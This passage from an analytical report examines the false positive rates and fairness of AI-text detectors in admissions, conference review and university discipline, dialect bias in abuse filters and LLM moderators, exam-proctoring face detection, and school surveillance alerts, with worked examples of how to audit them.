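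## Detectors in use: admissions, conferences and student discipline

When an institution uses a detector, what happens to an honest writer depends on the error rate, which labels the institution acts on, and whether the writer can respond. Records from admissions and conferences are fairly informative about this because somebody scored every text, whereas university disciplinary records usually cover only students whom a teacher or a detector already suspected.

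### Six years of admissions essays

Isley and colleagues had 7,462 applications to the American master's programme, from three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and three after. Each application included five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants signed a statement that they had received no prohibited writing or translation help, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. A correct flag on an essay from 2023 onwards therefore indicates that the applicant broke a rule, but the same flag would not indicate this in a course that allows AI editing.

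The researchers ran GPTZero and Pangram on the essays from 2020 to 2022 and counted every flag as a false positive. The table gives the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay.

| Labels counted as flags | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
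| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

Counting "mixed" labels as flags raises Pangram's false positive rate from about 0.3% of applicants to about 8%. The increase to 11.9% in 2022 is too large to be chance. ChatGPT was released only one day before that year's deadline, so it is unlikely to explain the increase. Some applicants may have used older AI paraphrasing tools, in which case a few of these flags were correct. If not, the error rate can change substantially from one year's applicants to the next.

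The researchers compared false positive rates for international and domestic applicants and found no evidence of a gap, but the comparison was probably weak. They ran the same check for people who had taken an English test, but give no figures for either. The paper's standard errors imply about 3,800 applicants from before ChatGPT, so GPTZero's average false positive rate of 0.8% amounts to about 30 people. If the groups were the same size, 20 false positives among international applicants and 10 among domestic ones would not be a statistically significant difference, even though the rate would be twice as high. Pangram wrongly flagged about 300 applicants as "AI" or "mixed", which is enough to detect a doubling easily, so the same data could support a much stronger test.

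Limited English does not seem to explain why GPTZero flagged so many more international applicants in 2025. Flags were about equally common across GRE verbal scores, whereas errors caused by a small vocabulary should have fallen mainly on low scorers. The gap between international and domestic applicants was also wider than the gap between people who submitted English-test scores and people who didn't.

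File preparation also affected the results. The researchers had a language model remove headers, essay questions and formatting, and checked that it had not altered the essays themselves. Removing this material changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An admissions office that uploaded the original files could have received hundreds of extra flags.

### Suspicion without a detector

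The admissions office did not use a detector, but applicants whose essays GPTZero labelled as AI-written were still less likely to be admitted. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each labelled essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics. Applicants with at least one labelled essay had 2.32 on average, which corresponds to a total difference of about 3.5 percentage points. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of this.

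An experiment suggests that readers were acting on their own suspicions. Five admissions staff judged up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI. They did better than chance, with an accuracy index of 0.70. But the published figures imply that they placed about a third of the essays labelled as human on the "AI" side of the scale, a false positive rate far above either detector's.

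Staff also gave lower marks to essays they suspected. Each step towards "very likely AI" on the six-point scale lowered the quality rating by about 0.11 points, after adjustment for the essay's measured quality and for GPTZero's label. An honest applicant whose essay looked AI-written would probably have lost marks without being told of the suspicion or given a chance to respond.

Several universities have given up detectors. Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports on the trend in the United States, and Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) adds Waterloo in Canada and Curtin in Australia. Staff can still wrongly suspect students without the software, so an audit should check whether they do so more often with L2 writers than with native speakers.

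### The NeurIPS screen

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on every submission to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to write the papers themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs rejected 178 of 969 submissions without review and said they would reject another 123 unless the authors provided evidence of their own work (NeurIPS blog, 2026).

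A paper's score was the share of its passages that Pangram flagged. With the default passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored at least 90%. The chairs switched to passages of about 100 words, and the figure fell to 12.7%. They then applied different thresholds to different authors:

| Decision | Score | Other condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | None | 77 |
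| Rejected | 80% or more | Several solo papers by one author, or another rejected paper | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | Authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

Under the 50% rule, an author who truthfully declares that she used no AI has her paper rejected, normally without appeal, if the detector wrongly gives it a score of 60%. A paper with the same score stays under consideration if its author admits to some AI use. The chairs treat a high score as evidence that a declaration of no AI use is false, which is reasonable only if false positives are very rare among people who make that declaration.

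False positives are probably rare among papers written without any AI. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness in computing scored 50% or higher on Pangram. A sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of 1.9%, or about 18 papers out of 969. But to give such a paper a score of 50%, Pangram would have to misclassify half its passages, and it seldom misclassifies a human-written passage.

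The greater risk is to authors who used AI only in ways the track allowed. The chairs had a model edit ten human-written passages in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits, but zero flags in ten passages is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. In the experiment by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 64% of the older AI-refined abstracts. Their prompt, however, invited heavier editing than the chairs' lightest edits, which covered only spelling, grammar and awkward phrasing. An author's instructions to a model could resemble either.

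This matters for authors from non-English-speaking countries, who have more reason to use translation or heavy line editing. The chairs class both as "borderline permissible". They report no comparison of scores or rejections by authors' country or first language like the one Evanko and Di Natale made for cancer-research abstracts.

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* recounts the debate that followed a rejected author's complaint on Reddit, including the charge of circular reasoning. The extra scrutiny of solo authors shows how circularity can arise. *An analysis of AI generated content*, which applied the NeurIPS method to workshop submissions, found that solo papers and papers by repeat first authors tended to score higher. Solo authorship is a useful warning sign if those scores are accurate, but they come from the same detector, so if it tends to misjudge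 solo authors' style, its errors would appear to justify a lower threshold for them.

Pangram published a scan of the papers and peer reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and 9% of papers as more than half AI-generated. The figure for papers is probably too low because organisers had rejected and removed some AI-generated papers before the scan. The company reports that its detector never confused a fully human review from 2022 with a fully AI-generated one.

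### Allegations and findings at universities

University figures are hard to compare because institutions count different things. An allegation means somebody suspected a student. A finding means a panel or official decided against the student, and an overturned finding means somebody later withdrew that decision.

The University of Sydney's *Academic integrity* (2026) reports that international students accounted for 71.6% of reported breaches in 2024 and 49.8% of coursework enrolments, or about 2.5 times as many reports per student as domestic students. This gap is weak evidence about AI detectors because the reports cover allegations of every kind. They include contract cheating, in which students pay others to do their work, and the university says the sellers particularly target international students.

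*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that internal documents at Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated" and told Bergin that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of referrals concerned AI and three-quarters of all referrals led to findings, at least 87% of the findings should have concerned AI. The figures are therefore inconsistent unless many students referred for AI were found to have broken a different rule.

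The quarter of referrals that were dismissed is not a false positive rate either, because it is a share of referrals rather than of honest students, and a panel may dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of proof. ACU also said that it immediately dismissed any case resting on Turnitin's detector alone, but emails and documents that Bergin obtained indicate that it regularly relied on the detector's report. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job.

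Deakin University's *Student Academic Integrity* reports 2,601 proven breaches in 2024, of which 687 involved generative AI, or about 11 per 1,000 course enrolments. The University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-271 Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 1,473 confirmed cases over six years, but the university could not say how many involved AI without reading every file.

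| University | Stage counted | AI cases | Comparison between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Sydney, 2024 | Reported breaches | Not given | International students over-represented |
| ACU, 2024 | Referrals | About 90%, disputed | None |
| Deakin University, 2024 | Proven breaches | 687 of 2,601 | None |
| University of East Anglia, 2019–2025 | Confirmed breaches | Not recorded separately | None |

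Some widely repeated numbers are estimates rather than counts. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* repeats Vanderbilt University's figure of 750 wrongly flagged papers, which came from multiplying about 75,000 papers by Turnitin's advertised 1% error rate. The estimate assumes students wrote all 75,000 papers without AI, and it doesn't show how many students Vanderbilt accused.

### What the ombudsman decided

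Students in England and Wales can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). In one case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), a university said an international student had admitted to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The transcript instead recorded that the student had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university had also failed to consider whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. The OIA partly upheld the complaint and recommended a fresh decision on the misconduct allegations. It accepted a separate finding of collusion as reasonable.

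In another case, a university withheld its evidence from an international student until after an oral examination, then rejected the student's explanation about Grammarly without giving reasons. The OIA upheld that complaint. It also upheld a complaint from an autistic student. The software had flagged an earlier essay by this student, which the university then accepted as the student's own.

Those are three of the six complaints in the set. In the fourth, the university agreed to reconsider a finding based on a Turnitin flag and false references. The OIA rejected the other two. One came from a student who had admitted undeclared AI use, and the other was about a marker's AI-written feedback rather than an accusation against a student.

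The cases are better evidence of unfair procedure than of detector error. Aformeziem treats them as the predictable result of using unreliable tools on international students, but the OIA did not decide whether the students had used AI, and a university told to reconsider could still reach the same finding. Only the summary of the autistic student's case reports that the university later withdrew its finding. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, describes a student at the University of Houston-Downtown who successfully appealed against an F.

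No one can estimate an error rate from complaints either. The OIA's *Casework note* says that few students complain about AI cases, and that those given light penalties may be less likely to complain. International students may have more reason to fight a serious charge. The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) explains that they can lose their visas if they are suspended or expelled.

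### What students report

Surveys could reach students who never appealed, but the available ones mostly don't measure false accusations. In a comment on Aformeziem's article, a representative of the study-support company Studiosity reports that 75% of students who use AI, and 81% of international students, feel stressed about being falsely accused. The survey behind these figures had 10,330 responses across several countries, according to Studiosity's *2026 Australian Student Wellbeing Report* (2026). The difference in worry could reflect the higher stakes for international students as easily as a difference in how often they are accused.

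In the research behind the University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, only 22 of 771 students said they had ever faced a misconduct investigation of any kind. A survey of that size could not reliably compare false accusation rates between language groups, even if it also asked which students were innocent.

Other surveys suggest that AI use itself differs between groups. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) lists non-native speakers among the regular users in a survey of over 6,000 students at UK universities. Wonkhe's *Black and Asian students use AI most carefully* discusses an 18-point ethnic gap in AI use and attributes about 3 points of it to the concentration of Black students in London. Regular use does not necessarily break any rule, but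 these differences make it harder to tell whether a gap in accusations reflects a gap in errors.

### The selective-labels problem

A university normally investigates only the students whom somebody flags, so only those cases receive a verdict. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. A penalty does not prove guilt, because a student may accept one to end the matter. A recorded confession does not prove it either, since the synonym case shows that the record may be wrong about whether the student confessed.

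Suppose a university has 10,000 native speakers and 10,000 L2 writers, and 1,000 students in each group use AI against the rules. A detector catches 900 of the 1,000 in each group and flags 1% of honest native speakers. It flags 5% of honest L2 writers if it is biased and 1% if it is fair. Suppose also that misconduct panels never clear a guilty student. They clear two-thirds of flagged honest native speakers but only a fifth of flagged honest L2 writers, who find it harder to defend themselves in an oral examination.

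| | Native speakers | L2 writers, biased detector | L2 writers, fair detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest students flagged | 90 | 450 | 90 |
| All students flagged | 990 | 1,350 | 990 |
| Students cleared | 60 | 90 | 18 |
| Share of flags dismissed | 6.1% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| Findings of misconduct | 930 | 1,260 | 972 |
| Findings against honest students | 30 | 360 | 72 |

The university can see every row except the first and the last. The two groups cheat equally, but with the biased detector the university punishes 360 honest L2 writers and 30 honest native speakers. Panels dismiss about the same share of flags in both groups, so the detector looks equally reliable for each, and the extra findings against L2 writers make them look more likely to cheat.

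Judging by dismissals, the fair detector appears to wrongly flag native speakers more than three times as often as non-native speakers. The panels' decisions create this entire gap.

Missed cases can also create a false gap. If native speakers had better tools for disguising AI text and the detector caught only 450 of their 1,000 users, the university would record 480 findings against them and 972 against L2 writers, even with the fair detector. L2 writers would appear to have cheated about twice as often. The OIA makes the general point in its casework note that complaints data can't reveal undetected AI use, and Deakin University expects its true rates to be higher than its figures.

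### Records that would allow an audit

Jamie Paris, who teaches English at the University of Manitoba, has called on universities to publish the demographics of the students they accuse and the students they punish. That would improve on most current reports, but in the example above it would still make the biased detector look fair.

An auditor also needs the scores of all submissions, including those below the threshold, with the date, the detector's version and the exact text it received. Isley and colleagues' experience with headers and formatting shows why the exact text matters. For each suspected student, the record should show whether a teacher became suspicious before or after seeing the score. It should also list the allegation, finding, penalty and appeal separately, with the reason for any reversal. First language and disability can be kept in a separate file that only the auditor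 can link to the cases.

Recording the type of offence at the time takes almost no time. The University of East Anglia estimated that recovering this information from its old files would take 245.5 hours, at ten minutes per file. In Ireland, where universities reported at least 416 suspected AI cases, the Irish Examiner's *416 cases of students suspected of using AI to cheat* found that several institutions still kept no separate figure. Relying on older categories, such as plagiarism, can also hide a change in behaviour. Confirmed plagiarism at UK universities fell from 19 to 15.2 cases per 1,000 students as AI tools spread, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*.

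To estimate missed cases, the university has to examine a random sample of unflagged work by the same procedure, ideally with investigators who don't know which students the detector flagged. In the example with the fair detector, 9,010 L2 writers were not flagged. If the university examined 500 of them and found six AI users, each would represent about 18 students, giving an estimate of 108 missed users. The 95% interval would be roughly 40 to 230, so a useful comparison between groups would need a larger sample. The university should tell students about the sampling in advance and should not penalise anyone based on the results.

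Such a sample improves the estimate of the false negative rate but does little for the false positive rate, because about 9,000 L2 writers are honest whether 40 or 230 AI users escaped detection. The main uncertainty is how many of the flagged students are honest. An auditor who trusted the panels would count only the 18 cleared students as false positives and get a rate of 0.2% instead of 1%.

To find that error, the university has to run its detector on work whose authorship is known without a panel's verdict, such as archived essays from before ChatGPT or newer ones written under supervision. With the students' consent, it could also put some of the supervised essays through mock hearings, without telling the panels which essays those were, and count how often the panels found honest students in each group guilty.

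## Audits of abuse filters and exam proctoring

Auditors of abuse filters have to ask people to judge each post, and they count a flag as a false positive if those people considered the post harmless. They can't rely on dates, as auditors of AI-text detectors can when they treat essays from before ChatGPT as human-written. Filters usually learn from the same kind of judgements, called labels. If the people who label posts mistake a dialect for abuse, the filter can learn their mistake, and an audit based on similar labels may not reveal it.

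### How dialect bias enters a filter

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Software estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Tweets with higher estimates were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (about 0.35).

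The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection labelled 46.3% of non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the English typical of white Americans on Twitter. The other classifier labelled 26.0% of non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

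These rates don't describe everyday conversation, because the smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech lexicon, and crowdworkers labelled 83% of its tweets offensive or hateful. On ordinary tweets, the same classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. When Sap and colleagues compared authors by self-reported race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people.

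Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections, including both of those. They ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose language a statistical model associated with Black or white Americans. Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the results are flag rates rather than false positive rates. To allow for differences in vocabulary, they also made comparisons limited to tweets containing the same word, a form of matching. The table counts a tweet as flagged if the classifier classified it as hateful, offensive or abusive.

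| Training collection | Tweets compared | Black-aligned flagged | White-aligned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | All | 22% | 8% |
| Smaller | Containing the n-word spelt with "-a" | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Larger | All | 29% | 14% |
| Larger | Containing the n-word spelt with "-a" | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The word appeared in 2.25% of black-aligned tweets but only 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and African Americans typically use this spelling innocuously. Because the word alone is enough to trigger a flag, the gap in flag rates between the two groups almost disappears among tweets that contain it. Matching tweets on the word therefore hides a disadvantage, just as matching essays on perplexity does.

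Even so, the word explains little of the overall gap. Together with a common sexist insult that Davidson and colleagues also tested, it accounts for at most 3.3 of the 14 percentage points in the smaller collection. The rest must come from other features of the tweets or from real differences in how often they were abusive. The model that sorted the users also relied on vocabulary, so it may have selected people who often used words that the classifiers treat as abusive.

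### When the labels are biased, so is the error rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor has 1,000 harmless posts in African American English and 1,000 in white-aligned English. Annotators mistake 300 of the African American English posts and 50 of the white-aligned English posts for abuse. The filter was trained on similar labels, so it flags 90% of the posts that annotators misjudged and 4% of the others.

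| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts labelled abusive | 300 | 50 |
| Flags on those posts | 270 | 45 |
| Harmless posts labelled harmless | 700 | 950 |
| Flags on those posts | 28 | 38 |
| Measured false positive rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| True false positive rate | 29.8% | 8.3% |

The audit treats the misjudged posts as abuse, so it counts flags on them as correct and finds no gap. If annotators mislabel a share m of a group's harmless posts, and the filter flags a share C of those and a share F of the rest, the true false positive rate is

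mC + (1 − m)F.

Labelling mistakes can make a filter's false positive rate look too high or too low. For example, if annotators overlook abuse, the filter's correct flags on it count as errors. The gap of 37 percentage points that Sap and colleagues measured could therefore be too large or too small. It is probably too small if crowdworkers tended to mistake African American English for abuse, because some of the filter's wrong flags would then count as correct.

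Annotators' views can also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. On anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective, a widely used Google filter, were closer to the ratings of annotators with stronger racist beliefs.

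Some auditors avoid crowdworkers' labels by having experts write posts that are harmless by design, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. But readers may disagree that the posts are harmless. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report that native-speaking annotators labelled 55% of the posts in one such French set as hateful. A filter's false positive rate on the French posts depends heavily on whether the auditor accepts the writers' judgement or the annotators'.

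### Changing what annotators know, or who they are

Sap and colleagues tested whether telling annotators a tweet's dialect would change their labels. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under every condition. Without extra information, annotators judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. That fell to 33.1% when annotators were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

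The experiment shows that context affects the labels, but it does not show which labels are right. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that such prompts can also reinforce annotators' prejudices.

Another remedy is to have members of the affected group relabel the posts. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Kivlichan, 2022) describes an experiment in which African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and annotators from neither group labelled the same comments. An auditor can use such labels to calculate the filter's false positive rate separately for each set of annotators and see how much the gap depends on who did the labelling.

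Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators were more likely to see hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. Re-annotation by members of a group could therefore reduce the number of posts by the group that are labelled abusive while increasing the number of posts about it that are.

### Current filters and language-model moderators

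Google is withdrawing Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes reclaim. At least five people from the relevant community had labelled each post. WildGuard, which its developers designed mainly to check conversations with chatbots, flagged every post in which the slur was reclaimed.

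The systems did worst on the n-word, where nearly all of them agreed with the community's labels no more often than chance. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the systems, because annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt gave no context beyond a definition of the task.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt brought some models closer to the community's labels but made two worse. For ShieldGemma, a Google model, the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language did not break the rules. The model's average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change would reduce false positives but also cause the filter to miss more real abuse.

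Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test posts, which included harmless posts that resemble hate speech and hateful posts without slurs or swearing. The table shows results for Qwen3Guard 8B, a language model built to screen messages for harm. The accuracy columns can be compared with each other, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

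| Language | Harmless posts flagged | Implicit hate missed | Model's accuracy | Native annotators' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The model can barely tell hateful Hindi posts from harmless ones, and it flags few of either. An auditor who looked only at false positives would therefore wrongly conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. The harmless posts were deliberately difficult, so false positive rates for ordinary messages should be much lower. The developers built the model to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Some of the researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety filters, but they did not test its product.

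When an audit compares many languages, the gap between the highest and lowest error rates is also partly due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 posts per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 points. With 400 posts per language, the average gap would be 4.6 points. By a similar calculation, chance alone would produce about 6 or 7 of the 11 points between Polish and Hindi in the table. The researchers recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance produces.

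Swearing is still a common cause of false positives. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that AutoMod, the filter on the streaming site Twitch, had a low false positive rate overall, but that nearly 73% of its false positives in one dataset contained profanity. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, on average across languages, 38% of the 0.5% of tweets that AI models scored as most hateful were offensive but not hateful. A group that swears more in friendly conversation would therefore probably be wrongly flagged more often.

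None of these audits compares L2 writers with native speakers of the same language. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) raises the related concern that if some communities mix languages within a message more often than others, false flags and the delays of human review could fall mainly on them.

### Matched sentence pairs

Auditors can avoid relying on labels by changing one feature of a sentence and comparing the filter's scores. If the two versions are equally harmless, or equally abusive, a fair filter should score them the same. Sap and colleagues cite a pair in which Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as non-toxic.

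In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested how five commercial filters treat posts about different groups. They compared pairs of sentences that were identical except that one named a minority group and the other a dominant one. This tests for bias against the people a post mentions rather than the people who write it. They also tested the filters on labelled posts. On one partly machine-generated set, they report a false positive rate of up to 99% for Google's filter on posts about Jewish or disabled people. These tests date from 2024, so the products may have changed.

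Translating a whole sentence into a dialect is harder than swapping a name. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examined a widely used set of tweets in African American English paired with standard English versions. Crowdworkers rewrote the tweets under instructions that included changes to vocabulary and formality, so a difference in scores between the two versions could reflect those changes instead of dialect.

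In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that block harmful requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts in five dialects of English, producing the largest set of pairs among these studies. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a dialect associated with Mexican Americans. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

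Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, on a numerical measure of meaning. The typos hardly changed the false positive rate, so the filter was not simply reacting to unfamiliar text.

That measure also raises doubt about whether the paired prompts mean the same thing. The harmless Chicano English prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 between different prompts from the same category. Chicano English had the biggest jump in flags, and its harmless prompts were also the furthest from their originals by this measure. The measure may handle dialect badly, and translating the prompts back into standard English revealed little change in meaning, but no native speakers checked the translations.

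OpenAI's moderation filter showed no such gap, flagging about 0.2% of harmless prompts in every version. But it caught only 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

### Applying DIF to an abuse filter

An auditor could also apply differential item functioning (DIF) to real posts. The response is whether the filter flags a post. The focal group is people who write in African American English, and the reference group is those who write in white-aligned English. The matching variable is how severe the abuse in each post is, as rated by a panel of annotators. The auditor compares how often the filter flags each group's posts within each band of severity, for instance with the Mantel-Haenszel test.

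*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022) uses Rasch scaling, a method from exam research, to estimate how strict each annotator is and adjust each comment's score accordingly. This gives a better measure than a simple average of the panel's ratings, which would depend on which annotators happened to see each comment.

The weakest assumption is that posts with the same score are equally abusive in both groups. The adjustment corrects for an annotator who is strict about everything, but not for a panel that is strict about one dialect. Suppose the bands are "harmless", "rude" and "abusive", and the panel rates every harmless post in African American English as "rude". If the filter shares this bias, it might flag 20% of those posts and 20% of the truly rude posts in white-aligned English. The auditor would compare these two rates and find no matched gap, even if the filter flags only 2% of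 harmless posts in white-aligned English.

An auditor can partly check this assumption with Sachdeva and colleagues' method, which applies the logic of DIF to the annotators. The auditor could test whether speakers of the dialect rate posts written in it differently from non-speakers, after allowing for how strict each annotator is in general. A difference would mean that the severity score depends on who is on the panel, but the two groups may share a bias even if their ratings agree.

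### Exam proctoring: undetected faces and suspected cheating

Exam-proctoring software flags events such as a student's face disappearing from the webcam's view. Some products combine the flags into a rating of how urgently the instructor should review the recording. A student can therefore look suspicious because the software failed to detect a face that was in view.

Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022), in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, examined the reports that Respondus Monitor produced on 357 students in four courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They used photographs to classify the students by skin tone.

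| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

The proctoring software gave students with darker skin 4.9 more flags on average than those with lighter skin, and it was significantly more likely to give darker-skinned students a medium or high priority for review. About 80% of the difference in flags came from "missing from frame" flags, so a better face detector might remove most of it.

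Men and women had similar numbers of flags overall. The study's abstract says that women with the darkest skin were far more likely to be flagged than men with equally dark skin, but the sample had only 24 of these women and 17 of these men. The software detected the women's faces for 78% of the exam and the men's for 81%. The claim seems to rest mainly on gaps between darker and lighter skin that were statistically significant among women but not among men. That difference in significance could reflect the smaller number of men.

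To check whether differences in cheating could explain the gap, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that were still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of them by Black students. Since about 96% of the students appeared innocent, each group's flag rate should be close to its false positive rate. However, the researchers would have missed any cheating outside the camera's view.

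The priority ratings also did a poor job of identifying cheating. The software gave a medium or high rating to 4 of the 12 suspected cheaters, or 33%, compared with 18% of all students. With so few suspects, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Students with darker skin were slightly more likely to be lit from behind or the side, which can make a face harder to detect, but the researchers doubt that lighting explains such large gaps. They noted whether each student left the frame but not how often, so they could not match students on the behaviour the flags are meant to record.

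### Disability

The evidence on disability is mostly qualitative. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) reports interviews with students who had disability accommodations. They feared that the software would misinterpret their behaviour, and this worry made the exam more mentally demanding. Interviews can't show how much more often disabled students are flagged.

Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage* describes a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. According to the report, proctoring systems more often flag disabled students, who may need longer toilet breaks, screen readers or dictation software. The article also describes a law-school applicant with approved breaks whose remote proctor, a person rather than software, would not let her use the toilet.

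An auditor could compare flags on students with and without accommodations, and separately count the flags raised during an approved break or by approved equipment. These flags are false positives by definition, so nobody would have to judge whether the student was cheating.

### From a flag to an accusation

In October 2020, proctoring software flagged 3,190 of the nearly 9,000 people who took California's bar exam online. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argued that the vast majority of those flagged had not cheated. If 1% of the candidates had cheated and the software had caught them all, about 97% of the flags would still have been wrong. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) says that people must review such flags to avoid penalising students unfairly, and notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence on how well remote proctoring detects cheating.

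Human review can add its own bias. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, studied proctors who combine AI signals with their own judgement. They found that the nationality of both the proctor and the test-taker may affect whether the proctor reports a violation, but gender and age do not. Differences in test-takers' behaviour could explain why reports vary with the test-taker's nationality, but are less likely to explain why they vary with the proctor's, provided that test-takers are assigned to proctors at random.

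Yoder-Himes and colleagues did not find out what instructors did with the flags on the 357 students. Across the University of Louisville, the software was never the main evidence in a reported case of cheating, and it was supporting evidence in only three cases. But instructors told the researchers informally that they often use the software to identify cheating and rarely report the cheating they find. If so, the university's misconduct records would omit most of the decisions that the flags influenced.

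## Monitors used to screen people for danger or fraud

Schools, welfare agencies and AI companies use automated monitors to screen very large numbers of people for the few who may be dangerous or dishonest. Because real cases are so rare, most flags are likely to be wrong, as in the polygraph calculations. A wrong flag can do more harm than an accusation of using a chatbot, because it may lead to police involvement, a compulsory psychiatric examination or the loss of a payment the person needs.

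### Alerts about schoolchildren

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of school district records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, and over 200 were false alarms about homework.

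A little over a third of the alerts were correct, counting any that staff thought worth their attention. The share is much lower if only imminent threats of suicide or violence count. Officials said the software had detected dozens of these, but even 60 would be only 5% of 1,200 alerts.

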